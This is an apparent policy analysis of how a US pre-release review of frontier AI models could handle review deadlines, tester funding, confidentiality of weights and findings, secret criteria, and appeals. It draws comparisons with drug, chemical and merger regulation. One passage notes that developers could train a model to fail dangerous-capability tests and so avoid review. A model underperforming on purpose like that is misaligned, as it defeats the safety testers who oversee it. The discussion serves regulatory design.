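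Release by default can give developers a reason to delay testing under the American AI Security Act. A developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations if the NSA finishes by the last permitted day, but if the NSA finishes a day later, the developer may already have launched without following them. A developer that expects unwelcome recommendations therefore gains from answering the NSA slowly, unless the days it takes to answer don't count toward the deadline.

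The bill's implementing rules will also need a second, shorter deadline for checking fixes. Suppose the NSA recommends a new filter on day 30 and the developer builds it in two weeks. The NSA then has to check that the filter works, and without a time limit on that check, the hold could continue after the official review has ended. Seven days would probably be enough to check a single fix.

### Should a missed deadline mean release?

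OpenAI's blueprint contains the clearest case for release by default. Congress would set a time limit for CAISI's evaluations, and if CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", developers could deploy "without penalty". OpenAI wants to protect iterative deployment (releasing a series of improved versions and learning from each) and to avoid a single institutional gatekeeper. It would also let developers share models with outside testers before or during CAISI's review.

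This is a reasonable way to keep an agency from blocking deployment by doing nothing. Developers can't fix CAISI's staffing, and it seems unfair to penalize them for a shortage that Congress created. The blueprint would also postpone mandatory evaluations until CAISI had enough expertise and capacity to carry them out, which should make missed deadlines less common.

Khan objects that the requirement would bind least when CAISI has the least capacity. During a rush of new models, CAISI would need the most time, and the most models would be released untested because the deadline had passed. She suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

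Khan's criticism is the stronger of the two, because developers influence how busy the tester is. A company with three new models could submit them all in the same week, perhaps for ordinary commercial reasons, and expect CAISI not to finish in time. But an extension solves the problem only if the rush is temporary.

### Seven models and two teams

A simple queue shows how quickly this can go wrong. Developers released around seven frontier models in September 2026, depending on what counts as frontier. Suppose the launches were four days apart, each model had gone to a government tester 30 days before its launch, and the tester had two teams that each needed 25 days per model. The teams take the models in order, starting on day 0, when the first one arrives.

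| Model | Submitted | Review | Planned launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Days 0–25 | Day 30 | On time |
| 2 | Day 4 | Days 4–29 | Day 34 | On time |
| 3 | Day 8 | Days 25–50 | Day 38 | 12 days late |
| 4 | Day 12 | Days 29–54 | Day 42 | 12 days late |
| 5 | Day 16 | Days 50–75 | Day 46 | 29 days late |
| 6 | Day 20 | Days 54–79 | Day 50 | 29 days late |
| 7 | Day 24 | Days 75–100 | Day 54 | 46 days late |

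Only two reviews finish on time, even though a review takes 25 days of work and the limit is 30 days. With release by default, models 3 and 4 launch about halfway through their reviews, and the last three launch before anyone has started testing them. If the default is a continued hold, all seven get a full review, but the developers lose a total of 128 days and the last model launches more than six weeks late.

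None of the seven reviews finishes within 21 days. Four finish within 45 days, and six finish within 30 days plus a 30-day extension. The seventh misses that 60-day limit by 16 days.

But this assumes that no more models arrive after the seventh. If a new model came every four days all year, two teams would fall further behind each month, and an extension would only postpone the failure. Each team would complete a review every 25 days, so the tester would need 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25 teams to keep up, or seven in practice.

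### Merger review

American merger law sets a deadline for government review but allows it to be extended. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the federal antitrust agencies. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can close the deal. If the agencies need longer, they issue a "second request" for documents and data, which extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied.

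The agencies don't have to prove anything to get this extra time, but they use it for only about 2 or 3 percent of notified deals. The companies can shorten the wait by answering quickly. A buyer that expects a second request can withdraw its notice once and refile within two business days without paying another fee. This gives the agency 30 more days, which may be enough to settle its concerns.

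In August 2021, during a surge in merger filings, the Federal Trade Commission began sending some companies letters warning that its investigation was still open and that if they closed their deals, they did so at their own risk. The deadline had passed, so the companies could go ahead, but the agency could still sue to break up the merged business.

Letting a merger proceed once the review deadline passes works better if someone can undo the deal later. Congress introduced the waiting period for mergers partly because breaking up a completed one was so slow. The government had fought for 17 years to undo one pipeline company's purchase of another. A developer can switch off a hosted AI model but cannot recall published weights. Release by default is therefore tolerable for many hosted models, but a missed deadline should never by itself allow a developer to publish weights.

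### New chemicals before and after 2016

As originally enacted in 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act required a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. The agency could extend the review to 180 days. If it took no action in that time, the manufacturer could begin production.

The company did not have to test the chemical first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. By then, the EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted. Many of the others were probably harmless, but there was too little data to be sure which.

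In 2016 Congress reversed the default. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical, and the manufacturer can start production only if the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, or issues an order with restrictions. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the chemical stays off the market until the agency makes its decision.

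The refund was sensible but too small to make much difference. In 2023 the GAO reported that the EPA had typically finished fewer than one in ten of these reviews within 90 days, and it blamed gaps in workforce planning. Companies also often agree to suspend the clock, since refusing might lead to an unfavourable finding. Congress had given the agency a much larger job without ensuring it had enough staff. A default hold for AI would probably produce the same backlog if CAISI kept its present budget.

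### Drug approval and user fees

Congress made a similar change to drug law in 1962, in response to thalidomide. Since then a company has needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, however long the agency takes. The statute gives the FDA 180 days to act, but the drug is neither approved nor rejected automatically if the agency misses that deadline. By the late 1980s reviews typically took more than two years.

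The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 sped up drug reviews without changing the default. Drug companies began paying fees, which the FDA used to hire hundreds of reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to a goal of eventually completing 90 percent of standard reviews within 12 months, later reduced to ten, and 90 percent of priority reviews within six. According to the GAO, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

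A drug does not reach the market just because the FDA misses its review goal, but the agency still has a strong reason to meet it. The fee programme expires every five years, and the FDA would have trouble persuading companies and Congress to renew it if it kept missing its goals. So a regulator can work fairly quickly even when products stay off the market until it approves them, provided it has enough money and something to lose by being slow.

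### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Faster reviews may have led to safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA's approvals had become concentrated in the weeks just before its new deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, looking at what happened once patients were using them.

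| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline. The intervals are very wide because the FDA withdraws few drugs, so moving two or three from one group to the other could change the result considerably.

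Later in 2008 Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues at the FDA wrote to the journal that the study's data contained errors, and that they found no reliable link to safety problems after correcting them. Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with three other co-authors in the American Journal of Political Science. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested one possible explanation: deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review.

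Another explanation is that hard cases take longest to review. Doubtful drugs would then be approved near the deadline and cause problems later, even if nobody had rushed. This is plausible, but if it were right, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly as those approved just before it.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found a related pattern around informal deadlines in 2021. Drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs approved at those times had more serious adverse effects. This makes the hard-case explanation less convincing, since the time of year doesn't affect how doubtful a drug is. Deadlines probably make some decisions worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the original odds ratios may well be too high.

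Deadline pressure could be greater in AI testing than at the FDA. An FDA reviewer who misses a goal only hurts their record, but an NSA reviewer would lose the chance to require changes at all if models are released by default when the deadline passes. The NSA reviewer might approve the model too readily, or send a long list of precautionary demands just before the deadline. An extension would help in both cases, provided the reviewer has to name the unfinished test that justifies it. Retesting models cleared in the last few days before a deadline would also be wise.

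### Paying for enough reviewers

In the queue example, the cheapest way to meet the deadlines is to hire more teams. Suppose a team has 20 specialists, and each costs $400,000 a year, including computing and secure offices. One team then costs $8 million a year, and the seven teams needed to keep up all year cost $56 million. CAISI's budget of $15 million would pay for fewer than two teams, even if it stopped all its other work.

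At least $100 million a year would pay for all seven teams and leave money for research. Sexton and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, both ask for that amount. In late June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But CAISI would receive none of the authorised money until Congress also passed an appropriation, which it could reduce or withhold in any year.

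Money alone would not be enough, because CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The administration now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the center fired one director within days of hiring them in April, lost the next after a few months, and stopped publishing its assessments. The article puts its budget at only $10 million. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. If those officials were leading reviews, the reviews could miss their deadlines whatever the budget.

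Fees from developers could make the funding more reliable. At one new model every four days, or about 90 a year, $56 million is a little over $600,000 per model. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug, and training a frontier model can easily cost over $100 million. Congress should require developers to pay on submission, so that the fee does not depend on the result. It should also keep up its own contribution, just as it made drug fees conditional on continued public spending.

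The main risk is that a regulator will start treating the companies that fund it as customers. The FDA negotiates its goals with industry before each renewal of the fee programme, so drug companies have a say in how long their own reviews should take. An AI testing body could consult developers about fees and timetables, but it should base the review period on its own records of how long good tests take.

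The default rule also affects whether developers will support paying fees for testing. Drug companies accepted fees because they could earn nothing from a drug until the FDA approved it. Under release by default, a slow tester can't hold up a release past the deadline and may even spare the developer some unwelcome recommendations, so the developer has little reason to lobby for a larger CAISI. A hold by default gives it a very good reason to do so. But it also gives politicians who dislike AI an easy way to stop releases, by refusing to fund the tester, which is the best argument for putting an upper limit on any hold.

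### The cost of delay

Critics of mandatory review argue that every day of waiting hurts users and helps America's rivals. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the concern that government action might "get in the way of" America's lead over China. CNA reports that Trump has since dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Gottheimer answers that his bill is meant to help the United States "win the race the right way".

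The drug-review evidence gives the critics some support. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that user fees, by speeding up access to drugs, had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, even if faster reviews were blamed for all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn. Faster review therefore did more good than harm, even if Carpenter was right about deadlines. But the worst harm from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, could be much larger than the harm from those drugs.

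A rough calculation shows when a delay is worth its cost. The new model in the earlier example adds $5.5 million a day to its developer's revenue, so a 30-day delay costs the developer $165 million. If users lose the same amount by having to use older models, the total cost is $330 million. If the model could cause $100 billion of damage, the review pays for itself by reducing the probability of that damage by about a third of a percentage point. If the most damage it could cause is $1 billion, the review would have to reduce the probability by 33 percentage points, which is hardly credible.

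These figures probably overstate the burden of a planned review. Developers already spend time testing models before launch, and the government could test alongside them. The delay also doesn't build up from one model to the next. If every model waits 30 days, the public stays 30 days behind, but the developer can keep training the next model in the meantime. The developer does lose a month of user feedback, which matters more for small updates than for entirely new models.

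Delays can also happen without a gate. The export-control letter in June took Anthropic's most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks, about as long as the review period in Warner's bill. A hospital can't prepare for a model that suddenly goes offline on a Friday evening the way it can for a launch date three weeks later.

Foreign competition matters most when a rival is very close behind. An American company could lose customers abroad during a 30-day review if a Chinese model of similar quality appeared in that time. The delay would matter much less if the rival needed six months to catch up. An open-ended hold is a much greater danger to competition than a fixed month. Chinese companies also have to complete their own security assessments before launching public chatbots at home. The United States should apply the same review to foreign developers selling there, so that American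 companies do not lose domestic customers to models that skipped it.

### A default that depends on the results

The default can vary by model. A covered model with clearly low screening scores could launch when its 30 days ended, even if the tester had not finished. The possible harm is small, and the developer can withdraw a hosted model if a later test finds a problem.

For a model with high or ambiguous scores, the tester could take one 30-day extension by naming the tests it still had to run. The deciding authority would have to decide by day 60 on whatever evidence it had. If it missed that deadline, it would refund the fee, and the developer could offer the model on its own servers to customers whose identity the developer had checked. Full public access and publication of the weights would still have to wait for a decision, which the developer could ask a court to compel.

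In the September example, suppose screening showed that three of the seven models needed a full review. If we ignore the short time spent on screening, two teams would finish at least two of the reviews within 30 days and any remaining one within its extension, whichever three models needed them. The other four models would launch on schedule.

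## Confidentiality of models, methods and results

A tester needs files that the developer normally keeps inside the company to review a model in 30 days. A thief who copied the weights would get most of the model's value without paying to train it. The government also has secrets to protect, mainly its test questions and classified information about what hostile states and criminals are attempting. Some test results are dangerous to disclose regardless of who owns them, because an attacker could copy the method from a precise account of how a tester got past a filter.

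A single confidentiality clause for models, methods and results would work badly. Model weights may need protection for years, while disclosing a jailbreak is often harmless once developers have fixed it. The criteria for a decision should seldom be secret.

### What US law already protects

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and face up to a year in prison. But the Act covers only disclosure, so an agency that ran a submitted model for its own purposes would not violate it. The Act also applies to few people outside the federal workforce, so it probably doesn't cover most contractors or the FRONTIER Act's private auditors. A developer could sue an auditor under ordinary trade-secret law, but the federal trade-secret law exempts otherwise lawful activity by government bodies.

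The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For information that companies had to submit, courts used to ask whether release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner that it will stay private.

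Weights and training methods easily meet that test. An unpublished finding that a model can help make a pathogen might also meet it if the tester had promised secrecy. Congress should therefore specify which findings to protect, so that protection doesn't depend on what an agency promises each developer. It has already exempted merger filings from FOIA by statute. Since 2009, any new law of this kind must expressly cite the relevant paragraph of FOIA, so omitting the citation could forfeit the protection.

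The Constitution also gives some protection, because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency disclosing its test data and using them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking, but only for data the company had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. From 1978 the law provided for disclosure, so a company that submitted data could not reasonably expect secrecy.

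An AI statute should therefore specify, before anyone submits a model, what the government will publish. Such a warning has limits, however. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. Publishing a model's safety results is much closer to the pesticide case, while publishing its training recipe would be more like the tobacco case.

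Compensation also comes too late to protect a secret. A developer might get none if hackers stole its weights from a government server, because the government would not have chosen to disclose them. Such theft is a realistic risk even at the NSA, which would receive models under two of the bills. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. Attackers used one in the WannaCry malware, which spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England.

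### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need them for the original purpose.

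The deletion rule is the most useful part for an American statute to copy. The tester should delete the weights once the review and any appeal are over. If it has recorded a cryptographic hash of the weights, it can still check the released version against that hash later.

Article 78 is weaker on enforcement because it does not define adequate cybersecurity and sets no penalty of its own for an official who leaks. The Commission may also share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, which could worry an American developer. The Article does preserve exceptions in European trade-secret law, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Any American penalty for leaks needs a similar exception for reports to Congress and inspectors general.

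### Rules for holding a submitted model

The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 makes access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are most of the subjects it should address, but the order leaves the details to the White House framework and creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised companies to weigh the intellectual-property and competitive implications before taking part.

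Some of the details have since leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed access logs. These precautions are sensible, but a developer legally required to hand over its model needs them written into the statute.

The most important addition is a purpose limit that allows the tester to use the model only for testing, release decisions and enforcement. Without one, the Defense Department could turn to the NSA's copy, including the version that does not refuse requests, for much of the unrestricted use that Anthropic had refused to allow. Another agency that wants to use the model for military operations or to investigate the developer's other business should have to buy access or get a court order.

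Confidential material also needs to be kept from competitors, some of which have links to the government's partners. *DualChem*, a chemistry test from Scale AI, is the first product of Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. There is no sign that Scale has misused anyone's secrets, but a company partly owned by a frontier developer should not handle a competitor's unreleased weights. It could still write test questions for government staff to run.

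Congress could draw on *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for the security standard. In it, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND define five levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand most operations by the most capable states. The statute should require the tester's security to be at least as strong as the developer's, because otherwise the law would give thieves an easier target.

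Limiting how fast data can leave the building is a cheap precaution. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the test network can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the model over it would take more than four days. The tester would have a good chance of noticing, provided someone was monitoring the network and nobody could plug in a drive.

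Tax law offers a better model for penalties than the Trade Secrets Act. Wilfully disclosing a tax return can lead to five years in prison, and the offence covers contractors and former employees. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor who leaked President Trump's tax records and those of thousands of other wealthy people, received that sentence in 2024. Taxpayers can also sue the government for damages when its employees improperly disclose a return. Developers should have a similar right, with damages capped so that one leak would not cost the government the full value of a frontier model.

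Staff who move to industry are harder to control because they cannot forget how a model works. A one-year ban on working on a former employer's models would not stop a tester from taking one developer's training methods to another. The simplest answer is to show those methods to very few people. Someone who tests a filter needs to use the model but usually does not need to know how the developer trained it. The few who see training methods should have a permanent duty of secrecy and a longer ban on similar work for a competitor. The government may have to pay them more to accept these terms.

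Anthropic would impose comparable duties on private evaluators. They could not copy, retain or disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, cost or size, and their security would have to match the sensitivity of their access. Otherwise they would generally be free to publish their views, including criticism of how the developer treated them. That freedom matters because a broad nondisclosure agreement could prevent an evaluator from revealing that it had too little time or access to test the model properly.

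### Criteria that developers cannot read

Government secrecy causes a different problem when it covers the rules of the review. Executive Order 14409 classified the cyber benchmarking process but did not classify the voluntary framework. The threshold for a covered model is also classified, and officials share it only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). When asked about the framework in August, a White House official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

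Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under FOIA that month and sued four government bodies on 1 September, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

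| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and related privileges |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and related privileges |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

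The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the grounds for refusing were valid.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, so the government now appears to treat at least part of the framework as classified. That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August. The claim about internal deliberations is also doubtful for the final framework, because the privilege for deliberations normally protects advice given before a decision, not the policy an agency adopts. The government has a better case for withholding the partners' names, which it says came from confidential customer lists, but it could still publish the criteria for choosing partners.

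The secrecy has already made the framework harder to use. Axios reported in September that officials presented it to companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to rely on memory. One person familiar with the framework summed up its definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The definition covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither term.

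Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the meeting might have to decide whether to take part without reading the terms. Developers of open-source models were largely absent from the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), though the framework excludes their models. Representative Trahan told Nolan (2026) that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

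Under a binding testing requirement, a developer could break the law by misjudging a rule it had never read, whereas it can decline to join a voluntary scheme it does not understand. FOIA offers some protection, because agencies generally have to publish their rules and cannot penalise someone for breaking an unpublished rule unless that person had actual notice of it. Properly classified rules are an exception, and courts have sometimes tolerated other secret rules. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a passenger's challenge to an unpublished airport identification policy, partly because airline staff had told him what it required.

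Security clearances would solve only part of the problem. A large developer can employ cleared staff to read the criteria, but a new company may have none, and getting a clearance can take months. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who generally cannot get one.

### Publishing the criteria without the questions

Test questions are worth keeping secret because a model trained on them can score well by remembering the answers. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, so Scale kept its 600 chemistry questions private. With dangerous capability tests, a developer could instead train its model to fail the questions and avoid a full review.

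The government can publish what it measures and how it scores the results without revealing the tests themselves. For example, it could announce that any model completing at least five of 20 simulated break-ins of a stated difficulty needs a full review, but keep the design of the 20 networks secret. It could also publish old tests once it had replaced them, so that outsiders could judge whether they were fair and developers could practise on realistic examples. De Mooy would also publish the standard of evidence, and thinks a developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will need a review.

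Publishing broad test categories such as network intrusion and pathogen production reveals very little about which attacks worry the government, because the bills already name them. Publishing a criterion is riskier when it reflects intelligence that a particular group is trying a particular method. In that case, the tester should be able to add a classified test, but a result from it should lead to an unclassified explanation of the danger that omits only the source and sensitive details. How much of the case against it a developer can see is a matter for the appeals process.

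### Findings that would help an attacker

Software researchers have long reported security flaws privately to the company responsible, given it a fixed period to repair them, often 90 days, and then published their findings. A tester could handle most jailbreaks the same way. It should also warn other developers immediately, because a technique that works on one model often works on several. If the original developer could keep the finding secret, users of other vulnerable models would remain exposed.

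Some biological findings should never become public, because the human vulnerabilities they reveal can't be fixed the way software flaws can, but a few people outside the government still need the details. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended removing the methods from two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. Officials hoped to give the full versions to scientists who needed them but had no workable system for doing so. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers and new information, and journals published both in full. An AI statute should set up a restricted channel for sharing such findings in advance, with named categories of recipients such as vaccine researchers and other developers' security teams.

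Most other findings can go into a public summary, released on launch day. It would give the scores in each risk category, the safeguards required, any tests the tester could not finish and the reason for the decision. The FDA similarly posts its reviews, with trade secrets removed, within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The deciding authority would get the complete file, including the tester's transcripts.

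The law has to require publication, because agencies can otherwise stop publishing whenever it becomes inconvenient. Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped releasing its model reports, according to *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press story carried by N+. CBS News noted that the voluntary framework does not require the government or the developer to publish results or even disclose that a review took place. De Mooy asks for annual figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews. An agency that failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general.

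### Who decides what to redact

Existing rules and proposals let developers redact their own public reports, but they differ on who else sees the full text:

| Rule or proposal | Grounds for redaction | What the developer must explain | Who gets the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Character of and justification for each redaction, as far as possible | No automatic recipient; developer keeps it for five years |
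| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Trade secrets, public safety, privacy, other laws | Nothing | State officials on request, except where federal law prevents it |
| Anthropic's framework | Trade secrets, public safety, model security, national security, other laws | Nature of each redaction | Independent evaluator |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Security, trade secrets, proprietary information | Not specified | Not specified |

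New York has since amended its act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as part of an approach that relies on companies to disclose evidence and on government to verify it. SB 53's redaction rule makes verification harder, because the state may have to start an investigation to learn what a developer removed.

Anthropic's version is stronger because the evaluator would publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. Hiding a bad result would be embarrassing for a developer if its evaluator could publicly say that something important was missing. But the evaluator could not order the developer to restore the redacted text, and an evaluator that depended on the developer for future work might soften its criticism.

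Khan makes the same criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, where the developer would write the report and choose what to withhold under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The annual audit would not check the redactions. She recommends filing a confidential full version with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes.

Chemical regulation shows why whoever reviews confidentiality claims needs the time and the duty to check them. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals included information that companies claimed was confidential, and that the Environmental Protection Agency lacked the resources to challenge many of these claims. Congress tightened the rules in 2016. Companies now have to justify most claims when they make them, the agency must review a representative sample of at least a quarter of most kinds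 of claims, and protection usually expires after ten years unless the company renews it. For AI, ten years would be far too long, and two would probably be enough for most secrets other than model weights and hazardous biological details.

For AI models, an officer of the deciding authority who took no part in the tests should decide on redactions. The tester should not decide on them either, since it might want to hide its own mistakes. A good standard for the officer to apply is the one in Anthropic's framework, that a reader of the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the information. A developer could therefore redact the design of its filter but not the fact that the model completed 12 of 20 break-ins without it.

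The officer should have ten working days to rule and should notify the developer before publishing a disputed passage, because a court cannot make a published passage secret again. The authority should still publish the rest of the summary on launch day and mark the missing passage as disputed, so that readers know the developer's claim is under review.

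## Appeals and court review

A deciding authority will sometimes refuse a model it should have approved, or impose conditions that the test results do not justify. The developer then needs the mistake corrected while the model is still worth selling, and ordinary litigation is too slow for that. On 9 March 2026 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the company's label as a supply-chain risk. The court expedited the case but still took 200 days, ruling against Anthropic on 25 September, according to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The new model in the earlier examples adds $5.5 million a day to its developer's revenue, so a 200-day wait would cost $1.1 billion, and by then the developer would probably have a better model to sell.

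Anthropic also had to sue in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes with different rules on where to bring a challenge. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a court in California permanently blocked one designation, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, so the Defense Department can still remove the company's products from its systems. A release statute should send every challenge to a release decision to the same court.

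### The stages of an appeal

An authority that refuses a release must give its written reasons at the same time, because the developer needs them to appeal. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it received one supply chain risk determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March, ten days after filing its challenge. The statute behind that determination gives a company 60 days from notice to go to court, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). In an AI statute, the time limit should run from the day the developer receives the full reasons. Those reasons should identify the test results the authority relied on and explain why no condition on release would be enough. Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had a legal duty to try less intrusive measures first, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can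 Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Since the company lost, Congress should write that duty into the law.

The developer should see a draft of the refusal and have a chance to answer it. The developer might show that the tester set up a simulated network wrongly, or offer a stronger filter. An emergency can justify acting before hearing from the developer, but an unreleased model is seldom an emergency, because the hold already keeps it from the public. The authority would need to send the draft about 15 days before its own deadline to leave time for the answer.

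Next, people who did not make the decision should reconsider it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not meet this requirement, because the Secretary of Commerce chooses the hearing officer and makes the final determination on the Secretary's own provisional emergency orders. A developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of an order. The Secretary must then show "adequate evidence" for the order and decide within 30 days of the request.

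Aviation law has a better arrangement. If the FAA suspends a certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, for review. The Board has five days to decide whether there is an emergency and 60 days to decide the appeal. Congress could create a similar board for AI, but its members would need Senate confirmation. Under *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), a senior officer confirmed by the Senate must generally be able to review such a board's decisions, so Congress could not simply let three Commerce Department employees overrule the Secretary.

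Only then should the dispute reach a court. These limits would take a refusal through every stage in about three months, if the developer sued at once:

| Stage | Time limit | Record | Standard | The model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft refusal and answer | 10 days to answer, 5 more to decide | Tester's file and the developer's answer | The statute's test for release | Off the market |
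| Reconsideration | 20 days | The same file, plus any new tests | Fresh decision | Off the market, unless the board allows limited access |
| Court | 30 days to sue, 60 days for a ruling | The file as the board left it | Deference on technical findings, none on the law | Off the market, unless the court allows limited access |

If a bill left these points open, general administrative law would govern them, and some of its rules suit AI badly. For instance, a company usually has six years to sue a federal agency, and the court has no deadline to rule.

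### How closely a judge looks at the decision

Suppose the authority refuses to approve a model because it completed 12 of 20 simulated break-ins with its safeguards off, and the tester then found a way around those safeguards. The developer's expert replies that the simulated networks were unrealistically weak. The result in court depends largely on the standard of review, which is how far the judge may replace the authority's judgement with their own.

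| Standard | What the judge asks | When this refusal stands |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary and capricious | Did the agency consider the important evidence and explain its choice rationally? | If the authority gave a sensible answer to the expert's criticism |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person reach this finding on the whole record? | If a reasonable person could think the networks realistic enough |
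| Fresh decision | What is the right answer? | If the judge finds the tester more convincing than the expert |

The FRONTIER Act uses the arbitrary-and-capricious standard for final orders. The standard is deferential, but agencies do lose under it. In 1983 the Supreme Court set aside the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. The same year, in a case about nuclear waste, the Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", a description that fits frontier AI testing well.

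Drug law has courts review the FDA's factual findings for substantial evidence. For such findings, this standard differs little from the arbitrary-or-capricious standard, and the D.C. Circuit treats the two as essentially the same. Congress's more important choice is whether judges should defer to the authority's findings or decide the facts afresh. Deciding afresh best protects the developer against a biased agency, but a judge may then have to settle a dispute about network security on which specialists disagree. Deference seems right for technical findings, as long as the board that reconsiders the case has already reviewed them afresh. Judges would still decide for themselves what the statute means and whether the authority punished a company for its opinions.

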